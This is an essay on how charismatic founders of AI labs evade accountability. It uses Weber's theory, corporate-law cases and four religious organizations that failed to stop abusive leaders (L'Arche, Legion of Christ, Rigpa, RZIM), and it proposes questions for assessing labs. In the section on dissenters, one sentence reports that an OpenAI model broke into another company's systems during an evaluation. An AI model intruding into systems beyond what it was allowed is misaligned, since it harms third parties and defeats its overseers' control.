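# Holding charismatic, mission-driven founders of AI labs to account

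## What charismatic authority is and how it weakens accountability

Charismatic authority rests on followers' belief in a leader's extraordinary gifts. Sociologists first used the term for prophets and war heroes, and business writers now use it for company founders too. It matters for artificial intelligence because several of the companies that build the most capable AI models are led by a founder whose vision of what AI will do has won the trust of staff, investors and much of the public. This trust helps the company attract researchers who could work anywhere and funding for projects that may not make money for years. It also makes the founder harder to question and to remove, even where the company's rules give other people the power to do both.

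People in the industry call these companies AI labs, and their leaders are so well known that The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* opens with only their first names. Sam Altman co-founded and runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei co-founded and runs Anthropic. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and now leads it as part of Google. Elon Musk's xAI belongs to SpaceX, his rocket company. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook, now called Meta, and is spending heavily to catch up in AI. A company's shareholders normally elect a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

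### Weber's three types of authority

The standard account of charisma comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who asked why people keep obeying those who command them. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English version of part of his posthumous *Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) argued that habit, affection and self-interest are too unreliable to sustain a system of command. People must also believe that the person giving orders has a right to give them. Weber classified authority by the grounds for that belief.

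Under legal authority, people obey a body of rules, and they obey an officeholder only within the limits of the office. A chief executive has this authority when approving a budget, and so does any successor. Under traditional authority, people owe loyalty to someone whom custom has put in command, such as a hereditary chief, and custom limits what the chief may ask. Under charismatic authority, people obey a particular person because they trust that person's exceptional qualities. Weber did not expect any of these types to occur in pure form. The head of an AI lab always has some legal authority, which comes with the job, and may also have a good deal of charismatic authority.

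Charisma in Weber's sense depends on how followers regard the leader. He declined to judge whether the leader deserved that regard, and his examples range from shamans to Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a deliberate swindler. Calling a founder charismatic is therefore not an accusation. Followers give their recognition freely, but the leader believes they owe it and regards anyone who resists as "delinquent in duty".

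The belief also needs constant proof. A leader who goes too long without success will probably lose his authority, especially if his followers stop benefiting. Weber noted that in imperial China, droughts, floods and lost battles could force the emperor to do public penance or even abdicate. The transformation that an AI lab's founder promises may be years off, but the lab can offer a new model or a larger funding round as proof every few months. Each can strengthen belief in the founder without showing whether the founder's judgement about risk is any good.

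Charismatic authority fits poorly with rules. Weber's pure type has no fixed offices, careers or precedents. The leader calls people to serve, intervenes when he finds them inadequate, and decides each case afresh. No AI lab fits the pure type, since labs have payrolls and lawyers, but a lab can have a founder whose word overrides written procedure whenever the two conflict, and staff who see nothing odd in that.

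Routinization turns a leader's personal authority into offices, rules and procedures that can outlast the leader. Weber thought charisma could not stay stable without it, because followers want secure positions and somebody must eventually choose a successor.

Some technology founders may resist the change from charismatic leadership to governing by rules. The political scientist Henry Farrell suggested this in a blog post about Musk, who was then running Twitter. In *The Cult of the Founders*, Farrell (2023) called the idea a "half-developed theory" and said he was "not completely convinced" by it. He argues that Musk was a cult leader trying to manage a church. Prophets inspire devotion and often treat disagreement as close to heresy, while priests write rule books and enforce them. In the full text, later reprinted on Programmable Mutter as *The cult of the founders*, Farrell points out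 that when Twitter's rules stopped Musk from retaliating against an enemy, Musk changed the rules. Farrell guesses that other founders cheered him on partly because they too had set out to remake the world and found themselves buried in memos and personnel disputes.

This is an interpretation of one man's conduct at a social media company, and Farrell does not test it. The political theorist Carla Ibled gives it some indirect support in *‘Founder as Victim, Founder as God’*, finding that Musk and the investor Peter Thiel imagine the founder as the enlightened leader of a redeemed social order. But how two men imagine founders is weak evidence of how founders in general run companies. Anthropic looks like a counterexample. Its founders routinized their own authority, at least on paper, by setting up a body of trustees to elect most of the board.

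### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a paper on European Union institutions, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which the word often means little more than good behaviour, and it lets an observer check whether accountability is missing. In a lab, the actor is the founder, and the forum may be the board, a court, a regulator or, less formally, the staff.

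Bovens argues that an actor who cannot face consequences is merely supplying information. Those consequences can be less drastic than dismissal, such as a veto or a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them. Transparency alone is also not enough, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will examine it. A founder who writes long essays on the dangers of AI and gives three-hour interviews may be unusually open and still, on this definition, be accountable to nobody.

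### How charisma disables each part

A founder's following can stop every part of this relationship from working without changing anyone's written powers. Suppose a lab is a few weeks from releasing a new model.

Founders can explain only what they know, and charismatic authority can keep bad news from reaching them intact. When people's standing depends on the leader's approval, they learn which news loses them that approval, and they soften it. At the imaginary lab, testers find eleven ways to make the model write working attack code. Their manager knows that the founder has promised investors a spring release, and reports "some open items". The founder repeats this to the board in good faith, so the explanation leaves out the main fact even though nobody has told an outright lie.

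Directors stop asking questions when doubt looks like disloyalty. Pressure from the founder is one cause, but the directors' own deference may be the larger one. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2023) examines chief executives whom investors believe to be uniquely valuable. It argues that even directors with no ties to such a person may hold back, because they share the belief and trust his judgement more than their own. If that is right, appointing more independent directors might not help much. At the imaginary lab, a new director asks why safety testing has shrunk from six weeks to two. The founder answers patiently. Over dinner, a fellow director asks her whether she still believes in what they are building, and at the next meeting she doesn't ask her follow-up question.

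An organization's judgement of its own decisions depends on who still works there. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber describes how people rebuild their identity around an organization's values, so that leaving means giving up part of that identity. This can keep critics silent for a long time, and when they finally leave, the organization loses their criticism. Seven researchers at the imaginary lab opposed its last early release, and five have since resigned. When the board surveys the remaining staff about the new model, 96 percent favour releasing it, and the directors conclude that the earlier worries were overblown.

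Directors can always cite the urgency of the mission to postpone consequences. If the founder is racing to build a dangerous technology safely before someone careless builds it, enforcing almost any rule seems less important than avoiding delay. The imaginary lab has a policy that the board must suspend any executive who skips the release review, and the founder skips it. The directors agree that this broke the policy, but because a competitor is only four months behind, they put the matter off until after the launch. By then, the next launch is close. This excuse is hard to refuse because the race may be real.

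Founders can also be judged without consequences at companies that have no mission to save the world. Hamdani and Kastiel report that a majority of shareholders at the software company Oracle voted against the pay of its founder, Larry Ellison, six years in a row. The votes were not binding, and at the same six meetings shareholders re-elected Ellison to the board by wide margins. Hamdani and Kastiel think the most likely explanation is that investors disliked his pay but did not want to risk losing him.

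Hamdani and Kastiel see two limits to this kind of power. First, as Weber would have predicted, it lasts only as long as investors have faith in the leader. At Netflix, 73 percent of the votes in 2013 backed a proposal to separate the roles of chair and chief executive, and twenty-five governance proposals won majorities between 2013 and 2020. Netflix disregarded the results for years, then agreed to a more standard structure in 2022, after its share price fell sharply. Second, if investors credit a chief executive with 5 percent of the company's value, they will tolerate misconduct only if they expect it to cost less than that.

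This calculation is not reassuring for an AI lab, because it counts harm to outsiders only when that harm also hurts the company, through a lawsuit, a fine or a lost customer. Hamdani and Kastiel expect shareholders to tolerate misconduct that harms third parties, and most of the dangers that a lab's public purpose is supposed to guard against would fall on third parties. Hamdani and Kastiel's evidence also has weaknesses. It consists largely of well-known cases that fit the theory, plus one statistical study, which found shareholders more likely to side with management when the chief executive had won prestigious business awards. They also concede that no clear test separates a "superstar" from someone who is simply good at the job.

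### Personality, mission and votes

People discussing charismatic founders tend to conflate a persuasive personality, trust in a mission and control of votes. A persuasive personality influences the people in the room, and a sceptic can undo much of that influence by reading the figures afterwards.

Trust in a mission is the belief that a leader serves a purpose larger than profit and will keep serving it even when that requires sacrifice. Staff can place this trust in a leader who speaks awkwardly or whom most of them have never met. But the mission also gives them a standard for judging the leader. People who joined a lab to make AI safe may rebel if the founder seems to abandon that goal.

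Voting control is legal authority in Weber's sense. Someone who holds most of the votes can choose the directors even without other people's trust. Charismatic authority doesn't require votes and may draw on a founder's personality, mission or both.

A leader may have any of these without the others. Reed Hastings, the co-founder who led Netflix through those years of ignored proposals, held only a tiny fraction of its votes. Zuckerberg, whose shares carry a majority of the votes at Meta, could keep his post even if every employee lost faith in him. Altman is closer to Hastings. The Economist describes him as running OpenAI at the pleasure of his board. Yet when the board removed him in November 2023, employees and investors revolted and he soon returned. The legal scholar Chen Wang writes in *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that the episode nearly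 brought the company down, and counts Altman among the executives whose authority comes more from charisma than from the size of their shareholding.

Investors' trust can also give founders more voting power. Hamdani and Kastiel argue that founders whom investors think indispensable use that belief to bargain for shares with extra votes when their companies first sell stock to the public. The founders keep those votes even if investors later change their minds.

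Courts in Delaware, the state whose law governs many large American companies, have not settled whether a following can amount to legal control. In 2024 a judge there cancelled a pay award worth up to $56 billion that Tesla, the carmaker, had granted to Musk. She treated him as Tesla's controller although he owned only 21.9 percent of it. According to the law firm Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, she reasoned that his "superstar" status and his personal ties to the directors had kept the board from bargaining with him at arm's length. The state's supreme court restored the award in December 2025. Bell, Kristy and Grasso note in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission* that this decision leaves unanswered many of the questions about who counts as a controlling stockholder.

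## How spiritual organizations failed to stop abusive leaders

Investigators have examined at length how four spiritual organizations failed to hold charismatic leaders to account: L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together; the Legion of Christ, a Catholic religious order; Rigpa, an international Buddhist organization; and Ravi Zacharias International Ministries (RZIM), which argued the case for Christianity. In all four, people with the power to act heard warnings, but the abuse continued. The comparison with AI labs concerns how those people handled the warnings, and does not imply that any lab's founder has committed similar abuse.

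### Jean Vanier and L'Arche

Jean Vanier, a former naval officer who became one of the most admired Catholics of his time, founded L'Arche in 1964 with his spiritual mentor, the priest Thomas Philippe (Glatz, *Secrets, lies and patience*, 2023). By then, Church authorities had known for more than a decade that Philippe abused women. *Abuse and psychological coercion* (L'Arche International Study Commission, 2023) traces the first warnings to the circle around Eau Vive, a religious community near Paris that Philippe had founded and that Vanier joined in 1950.

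At the end of that year a senior official of the Paris diocese visited a convent where Philippe was a regular guest, sensed that something was wrong and sent him a severe letter. In March 1951 a friar found out what Philippe had been doing with several of the nuns. The prioress lost her post and Philippe had to stay away from the convent, but nobody told the Vatican. That May, two women from Eau Vive complained to Philippe's order, the Dominicans. Their complaints led the Holy Office, the Vatican department that policed doctrine, to open an investigation in April 1952. It did little until late 1955, after a graver allegation had come in. In May 1956 it found Philippe guilty of sexually abusing adult women, barred him from all ministry and broke up Eau Vive. A report to the Pope had already described Vanier as Philippe's "most fanatical disciple", though the Holy Office did not yet have definite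 proof that he shared in Philippe's sexual practices.

The sentence was severe, but nobody enforced it. Philippe had been under orders since 1952 not to contact the members of Eau Vive, but he kept directing Vanier through letters and secret meetings. The Dominicans told influential supporters about the charges, but this convinced several of them that the charges were slander. Vanier's parents and Eau Vive's management board took Philippe's side. In 1964 Philippe settled in the village where L'Arche started, and his remaining followers joined him there.

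Former insiders and victims spoke out about Philippe in 2014 and about Vanier later, according to Banerjee (2023), in *Report finds that L'Arche co-founder Jean Vanier sexually abused 25 women*. L'Arche asked an outside body and a historian to investigate. It published their conclusions in February 2020, the year after Vanier died, and then set up the study commission to find out how the abuse had happened. The commission's six researchers, including two historians, a sociologist and a psychiatrist, worked for two years in church archives and held 119 interviews with 89 people. Catholic News World's *New Report Released by L'Arche International on Jean Vanier Reveals New Findings* (2023) reports their main finding that 25 adult women, none of them disabled, had experienced a sexual act or intimate gesture with Vanier between 1952 and 2019. Not all of the women called it abuse, according to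 Sojourners' *Jean Vanier Began L'Arche to Cover Abusive 'Mystical-Sexual' Practices, Finds Report*.

Banerjee reports that the researchers found no sign of a cover-up, because the acts stayed within a small group around the two founders. If that is right, L'Arche's later leaders failed mainly because they did not know. The Vatican had held much of the information they needed since 1956.

### Marcial Maciel and the Legion of Christ

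Marcial Maciel founded the Legion of Christ in Mexico in 1941. *Vatican Knew About Legionary Founder Maciel's Abuse From 1943* (Pentin, 2019) describes an interview in which a cardinal disclosed that the Vatican had documents about Maciel's abusive conduct from as early as 1943. By autumn 1956, the Vatican had suspended him as head of the order and told him to get treatment for a morphine addiction.

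*Vatican's Pius XII archives shed light on another contentious chapter* (Winfield, 2024) describes successive drafts of a memo about Maciel from the Vatican's office for religious orders. On 1 October 1956, an official there wrote that Maciel must have no contact with his students until further notice, then crossed this out. The typed version from the next day mentions only medical help. All the versions show that a powerful cardinal protected Maciel, and according to other papers, the office could go no further because of "interventions by high-ranking personalities". After Pope Pius XII died in 1958, Maciel's supporters used the change of papacy to get him reinstated in early 1959.

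In 1957, the year after the suspension, the Legion introduced a private vow. According to Catholic News Agency's *Legion leadership may step down at next General Chapter*, it barred members from criticizing their superiors or their superiors' decisions. McBrien (2006), citing a book by the reporters Jason Berry and Gerald Renner, adds that members also promised to report anyone who did. Two of the Legion's regional directors later defended the vow's purpose in a letter quoted in Catholic News Agency's *Legion of Christ leaders express regret, take steps following Maciel revelations*, writing that it was meant to bring grievances to people who could resolve them and to prevent factions. Plenty of companies give the same reason for asking staff to use internal channels, but in the Legion that channel led up to Maciel. Superiors also served as confessors or spiritual directors to the men under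 them, so a member with doubts about his superior might have had to confide them to that superior. Pope Benedict XVI had both the vow and this practice abolished.

Nine victims filed formal charges against Maciel at the Vatican in 1998, and he denied them. The case stalled until 2004, as Martínez-Bordiú (2025) notes in *Consecrated women of Regnum Christi on the rebound despite 'deep wound'*. That November, Pope John Paul II still praised Maciel publicly. A Vatican official travelled to Mexico and the United States in early 2005 to interview the accusers, and in May 2006 the Vatican told Maciel to retire to a life of prayer and penance. Because of his age and health, it held no hearing. Its announcement gave no reasons and did not mention the victims, according to Type Investigations (2013).

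That vagueness let the Legion of Christ keep believing him. In its response, the Legion said that Maciel had declared his innocence and, following the example of Jesus, had chosen not to defend himself. It did not accept that the abuse had happened until March 2010, after Maciel's death and the discovery that he had fathered a daughter. Five bishops who had interviewed more than 1,000 members and read several hundred written testimonies then reported on the whole order. The Holy See (2010) concluded from their work that most members had known nothing of Maciel's other life, and that people around him had discredited and pushed aside those who doubted him, partly out of a "misguided concern" to protect the good the Legion was doing.

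In 2019, an internal commission of the Legion identified 175 minors abused by the order's priests since 1941, as Wooden (2019) reports in *Legionaries report 'chain of abuse' as victims went on to abuse others*. The abusers were 33 priests, including Maciel, who abused at least 60 of the minors. But the commission did not examine whether superiors had covered anything up, which is the question most relevant to oversight (National Catholic Register, *Legion of Christ Says 33 of its Priests Sexually Abused Minors*).

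### Sogyal Rinpoche and Rigpa

Maciel had superiors in Rome who were not his followers, but at Rigpa, the people who were supposed to supervise Sogyal Rinpoche, a well-known Tibetan teacher and author, were largely his own students. In *Report to the Boards of Trustees*, the lawyer Karen Baxter (2018) found that several senior people at Rigpa had known of serious concerns about him since at least the mid-1990s. Much of the detail comes from three former trustees, and Baxter presents parts of their accounts as testimony rather than as her own findings.

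One of them, Witness B, says women began describing abusive sexual relationships with Sogyal in the early 1990s. B raised the matter with him three times and believed his promises to change. After two more women came forward, B resigned in October 1992. In February 1994 another trustee, Witness C, presented concerns about money, sex and power to four senior students. When C tried to add the presentation to the minutes, one of the students told him to withdraw it. That July, B read an 18-page statement to a private meeting of senior figures. C recalls that when B finished, a member of Rigpa's management asked whether any of the information was "out there anywhere".

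Later that year an American student sued Sogyal and Rigpa for physical, mental and sexual abuse, and the case ended in a private settlement. Rigpa told the UK's charity regulator that it was drawing up guidelines on harassment, but it never introduced them. Its managers also didn't tell new trustees what had happened. Witness D joined the board in 2006 without hearing about any of it. He learned of a new allegation the next year and resigned within days.

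The arrangement broke down in July 2017, when eight former students sent Sogyal a letter accusing him of abuse. He retired the following month. That December, Rigpa hired Baxter's firm, Lewis Silkin, and Baxter took evidence from 22 witnesses, meeting people in three countries. Getting witnesses to talk took time, because some of the letter's signatories suspected a trap, and Rigpa had to promise not to sue them and to publish the result. Thirteen of the 22, including people who still held senior positions, said that Sogyal had hit them.

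Using the standard of proof of a British civil court, "more likely than not", Baxter found that Sogyal had subjected some students in his inner circle to serious physical, sexual and emotional abuse. She did not uphold every allegation. Sogyal, who had cancer, gave no interview. He denied ever intending harm, and Baxter did not treat his silence on the specifics as an admission. Her conclusions about three members of management deserve some caution because she did not give them a chance to reply. After publication, Rigpa's three main international leaders left their governance posts, according to Rigpa Fellowship's *Safeguarding & Governance Report*, and the Charity Commission disqualified one former trustee and removed another.

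### Ravi Zacharias and RZIM

Rigpa's trustees had mostly second-hand accounts, but RZIM's board had a written allegation and a file of evidence it could have opened at any time. In April 2017 a lawyer for a Canadian couple wrote to Ravi Zacharias, the evangelist who had founded the ministry. The letter accused him of exchanging sexually explicit messages with the wife and demanded $5 million. Within days the board's executive committee agreed to pay his legal costs, but it did not investigate. There is no record that anyone asked for an inquiry when the full board heard about the allegation.

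These details come from a later review by the consulting firm Guidepost Solutions, which interviewed more than 55 people. Christianity Today's *RZIM Spent Nearly $1M Suing Ravi Zacharias Abuse Victim* describes the review at length. Zacharias sued the couple for extortion and racketeering. His lawyers put his emails with the wife in a binder, and the executive committee agreed that only one member would have access to it. That member told Guidepost that he did not look inside until the case was over.

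The suit ended in a $250,000 settlement and a non-disclosure agreement. RZIM lent Zacharias the money, then gave him a $400,000 bonus to repay the loan and cover the tax. With more than $560,000 in lawyers' fees, the ministry had spent $960,000. It told the public it had spent nothing, which members of the executive committee knew was false.

Zacharias died in May 2020. That September the magazine Christianity Today published allegations by three women who had worked at spas he was involved in. RZIM first said it believed the claims were false, according to The Banner's *Investigation Concludes Ravi Zacharias Was Guilty of Sexual Misconduct* (2021). It then hired the law firm Miller & Martin to investigate. The investigation took about four months and relied on testimony from more than a dozen massage therapists, according to Goins-Phillips's *'Shocked and Grieved'* (2021). In a February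 2021 report, the firm confirmed serious sexual misconduct over many years and warned that there were probably victims it had not found.

Just before that report came out, Malhotra (2021), who relayed RZIM's statements to the press, wrote to the board's chairman alleging that senior leaders had kept evidence from him. She wrote that after some of Zacharias's emails leaked in early 2018, a consultant drew up a list of 32 unanswered questions about his conduct. Three years later, the chairman appeared not to know that the emails existed. She also alleged that when the spa workers came forward, one senior leader suggested hiring private investigators to look into their pasts. These are the recollections of one employee, who said she had not written earlier because she did not feel safe doing so.

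Guidepost judged the board more harshly. It found no evidence that anyone inside RZIM had known about the abuse of massage therapists, and it acknowledged that the directors might have been duped. But it concluded that they had chosen not to ask questions it was their job to ask, out of a "veneration (bordering on devotion)" for Zacharias. The two accounts suggest different remedies, since better information might have helped the chairman Malhotra describes but would have done little for a committee that already had the binder. RZIM's board disputed parts of Guidepost's review. It also kept the review private for seven months and published it less than an hour before a magazine story about it, as The Roys Report noted.

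### The recurring sequence

These organizations had different beliefs and legal structures but failed in much the same way. Followers gave the leader special status, and the people in charge then excused him from rules that bound everyone else. An inner circle controlled who saw him up close. When someone complained, the leader's defenders treated the complaint as that person's own moral or spiritual failing. Former members, victims or journalists exposed the abuse, usually long after the first warning.

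| Organization | First warning on record | Who received it | Public finding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L'Arche | 1951, about Philippe | Dominicans, then the Vatican | 2020 | 69 years |
| Legion of Christ | 1943 | The Vatican | 2010 | 67 years |
| Rigpa | 1992 | Trustees and Sogyal himself | 2018 | 26 years |
| RZIM | 2017 | Executive committee | 2021 | 4 years |

A leader's special status did harm by changing how followers interpreted his behavior and their own reactions to it. A former Rigpa instructor told Baxter that students learned to regard Sogyal's rages as compassion and their own disgust as a passing thought to let go. When people reason this way, it is hard to imagine anything the leader could do that would count against him.

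Exemptions from the rules were often small and easy to defend. RZIM had a policy against personal loans and ignored it for Zacharias. His legal bills were sent to a board member and kept in a confidential file, and finance staff paid them without reading them. An RZIM accountant wrote in an email that there were "no immediate consequences", and hoped nobody would ever hold the ministry to account.

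An inner circle protected the leader because people outside it could honestly describe a different experience of him. Sogyal's unpaid attendants dressed him, slept on his floor and, by several accounts, took regular beatings. Many students further away felt that he had helped them greatly, and said so. Loyal members of Eau Vive similarly separated Philippe's public teaching, which they called blameless, from his private teaching, which they said was none of the community's business. Sincere testimonials from more distant followers then made the accusers look like liars. The Holy See thought this had happened in the Legion, where the evident zeal of ordinary members persuaded outsiders that the charges must be false.

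Rigpa is the clearest case of an organization treating a complaint as a fault in the person who made it. Several students understood that they had entered a sacred bond with their teacher, called samaya, and that criticizing him would break it. They had learned that people who broke it went to the worst of the hells and put their families' health at risk. Buddhists disagree about what samaya requires. Baxter takes no side, but she had to find witnesses who would talk to her despite these beliefs. When Witness D resigned, a senior manager wrote to him that the allegations were an obstacle he could overcome with time and reflection. Baxter judged this part of a "proactive cover-up". RZIM had no such doctrine, but Malhotra recalls Zacharias urging his staff to stand together against "satanic type slander".

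Insiders usually knew about the abuse before outsiders and former members did. They had usually tried to act on it, then given up or left quietly, as Rigpa's trustees did. The people who succeeded could publish what they knew without the organization's consent. Even then, every public finding came after the leader had died or retired.

The Vatican is a partial exception, because in 1956 it acted against both Philippe and Maciel while they were active. But nobody enforced Philippe's sentence, and he came back. Maciel also came back, after the death of the pope who had approved his removal.

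### Why people went along

Scholars of new religious movements have tried to explain why followers find such leaders so hard to challenge. In *Crises of Charismatic Legitimacy and Violent Behavior in New Religious Movements* (2002), the sociologist Lorne Dawson builds on Weber's point that charisma is unstable, arguing that charismatic leaders must keep managing problems that ordinary officeholders mostly avoid. They must preserve an extraordinary image, keep producing successes, handle followers who identify with them intensely, and let the group develop institutions that don't replace them. A leader who is failing at this may demand more of followers, test their loyalty or play up outside threats. Dawson thinks such reactions helped lead to violence in a few groups.

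A leader's need to preserve his image helps explain why he keeps an inner circle, since he would soon look ordinary if everyone saw him up close. Zacharias's attacks on his critics also look like an effort to rally followers against an enemy. In other respects, Dawson's theory fits these cases badly. Dawson was explaining volatile groups in crisis, whereas L'Arche and the Legion grew for decades with the respect of governments and popes. Vanier became involved in Philippe's practices in 1952, twelve years before L'Arche existed, so a threat to his standing as its leader cannot have been the cause. The Legion also shows that routinization can entrench a leader rather than restrain him if he gets to write the rules. It had formal offices, superiors and vows, and one of those vows shielded the founder from criticism.

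Janja Lalich's *Bounded Choice* (2004) focuses on followers. She studied Heaven's Gate, the American group whose members killed themselves together in 1997, and the Democratic Workers Party, a Marxist organization in California she had once belonged to. Lalich argues that members of such groups do make choices, but weigh their options inside a closed system of belief. The leader's authority, a promise of total transformation, the group's rules and pressure from other members reinforce one another. An act that looks self-destructive from outside can then seem to members like the only reasonable choice.

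This describes Rigpa's inner circle well. Baxter observed that speaking out meant losing a teacher, a community and, to a degree, one's beliefs, and that the managers who failed to act faced the same losses. Witness D also fits the description. After resigning as a trustee, he went back to studying with Sogyal because he valued the teachings, and refused only to hold any position of responsibility. But he and two other trustees did object, so the system was not completely closed.

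Bounded choice explains much less about the people who had the most power to intervene. RZIM's directors did not live in a closed community, and they could have read a binder in one uncomfortable afternoon. The Vatican officials who softened Maciel's restrictions were not his disciples. Most members of L'Arche were outside the secret group and apparently did not know it existed. For these people, more ordinary motives seem sufficient: deference to important colleagues, fear of harming a good cause, and a preference for not finding out. A company's board can have all of these motives without being part of a cult.

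### What four scandals cannot show

These four cases are on record because oversight failed. Founders who behaved well, or whose boards stopped them early, are rarely the subject of long investigations, so the cases cannot show how often charismatic leadership leads to abuse. Four cases among fifty such organizations would be alarming, but four among five thousand might be no worse than the rate under leaders without charisma. Nobody knows the total, because there is no list of charismatic founders. The Legion can at least calculate a rate for its priests. *Legionaries of Christ present annual report on sexual abuse of minors* (de Cárdenas, 2023) reports at least 27 abusers among them between 1941 and 2022, or 1.9 percent. The order's 2019 report had counted 33, so the number of abusers can be uncertain even when the total number of priests is known.

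The recurring sequence has the same defect. Admired leaders, tight inner circles and impatience with critics probably exist in many organizations where nobody abuses anyone, so finding them at an AI lab would not be evidence of wrongdoing. To learn whether they predict abuse, researchers would have to choose organizations before knowing how they turned out and then follow them for years. The sample also leaves out groups that kept their abuse secret, which may bias it in the opposite direction.

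These cases are better evidence of how particular safeguards can fail than of how often they do. One well-documented failure is enough to prove that a board can decline to read evidence available to it, or that a sanction can lapse when the person who imposed it dies. A director can check for such gaps without knowing how common they are.

The warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. When Witness B spoke to Rigpa's managers in 1994, B withheld the women's names to protect their confidentiality. One manager told Baxter that they could not investigate complaints from people they could not identify. Baxter did not accept that as an excuse, given everything else the managers had heard. But anonymous, second-hand accusations against a respected person are hard to judge, and some are false. Inquiries into scandals rarely record the accusations that a board checked properly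 and was right to dismiss.

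## Assessing how far an AI lab relies on trust in its leader

An assessment should look at what happens when somebody disagrees with the founder, not just at whether the founder is admired, because many well-run companies have admired founders. Outsiders can do part of this from interviews, company filings and news reports. Employees can do more, because they know about objections that never became public. The five questions below are about events, since almost any company can describe its culture as open. A worrying answer to any of them may have an innocent explanation, which an assessor should rule out before counting the answer against the lab.

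| Question | Evidence that counts | Innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Who has told the leader no and prevailed? | Someone stopped a thing the leader wanted and kept their position | The leader consults early and drops bad ideas before anyone has to block them |
| Do dissenters stay? | A year later, critics still have their jobs, teams and computing budgets | People left because of illness, a better offer or their own start-up |
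| Who can rewrite safety commitments? | Someone outside management must agree, and has refused at least once | New facts made the old commitment unworkable |
| Do staff learn the strategy mainly from the leader? | Staff can get the figures and the opposing arguments from other people | The company is growing fast, and managers garble messages they pass down |
| What if the leader left tomorrow? | Decisions went ahead in the leader's absence, including unpopular ones | Any company would miss a capable chief executive |

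### Who has told the leader no

Anthropic has the most detailed public record on this question, mainly because of The Information's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (2026), a profile that relies heavily on unnamed sources. In most of its examples, Amodei gets his way. He rejected a director's proposal for a charm offensive to improve AI's public image. Filters meant to catch conversations about biological weapons were expensive to run and often flagged harmless conversations. Finance staff complained about them, but Amodei insisted on keeping them. Several investors said they had little influence on him, and one called him "more of a religious leader than he is a CEO".

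None of this is damning, because chief executives often turn down directors' marketing ideas, and a public benefit corporation is supposed to resist investors who care only about profit. Keeping the filters looks like restraint, because it cost Anthropic money, but it also shows that Amodei's view settled the matter. The same authority might let him remove a safeguard that his staff wanted to keep.

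The clearest refusal came in Anthropic's early days, when Camilla Clark, then Amodei's girlfriend and now his wife, discussed taking a post there or raising a fund to invest in it. The other co-founders were unreceptive because of the relationship, and she has never held a formal position at the company. Colleagues often give way to a founder on such things, so this counts in Anthropic's favour. But it happened years ago, and it is not clear how much Amodei wanted the plan. A recent case in which he lost an argument about strategy would be better evidence, and there may be several that have not leaked.

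OpenAI's directors told Altman no in the strongest possible way when they removed him in 2023, but they did not prevail.

### Whether dissenters stay

An employee who is publicly pessimistic about AI is not necessarily disagreeing with the lab's leader. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, replied on X that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, so Hubinger was not contradicting his boss, and his reply does not show that the company tolerates critics.

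Similarly, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories. Anthropic staff took little risk in signing a letter that their chief executive had also signed.

OpenAI offers a better test of whether a lab tolerates outspoken staff. After one of its models broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, Altman said that the industry "may have to" pace AI development. Leo Gao, a member of the technical staff, publicly went further, comparing what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and saying that survival depended on slowing down (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Whether this shows tolerance depends on how OpenAI treats Gao and others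 like him over the following year.

A resignation also needs careful interpretation. According to The State of AI, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. His complaint was about the race between labs, which a less revered chief executive would also face.

Departures at xAI are harder to interpret. Of the eleven people who founded it with Musk in 2023, six had left by February 2026, and most of the others followed within weeks. Some had reasons unrelated to Musk's leadership: Kyle Kosic joined OpenAI, Igor Babuschkin started an investment firm, and Greg Yang cited Lyme disease. Musk said that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it. Whatever the reasons, xAI has lost most of its co-founders, who are often the only colleagues able to argue with a founder as near-equals. The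 departures could still be taken as reassuring, since they suggest that the co-founders felt free to leave.

Anthropic has kept all seven of its co-founders. This might mean that they can disagree with Amodei and stay, or that they rarely disagree with him about anything important. To tell which, an assessor has to find particular disputes and learn what happened to the people who lost.

### Who can rewrite safety commitments

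Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped a central pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises to have in place as its models become more capable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, describes the pledge as a promise to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless Anthropic could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. The Information describes it as a promise not to release such models. Anthropic blamed competition and the lack of regulation for the change. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

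The charitable reading is that Anthropic was open about the change. It gave its reasons in public, when it could have kept the pledge on paper and found an excuse to ignore it later. The change also seems to have had support beyond Amodei, since Kaplan defended it. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trustees.

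Still, the pledge gave outsiders something to check, and without it they have to trust Anthropic's leaders to weigh each case well. In Weber's terms, this partly reverses routinization. Competition was already fierce when Anthropic made the pledge, but it may still have made the pledge unworkable. To rule out that explanation, an assessor would need to know what had changed, whether any director or trustee objected, and how any objection was handled.

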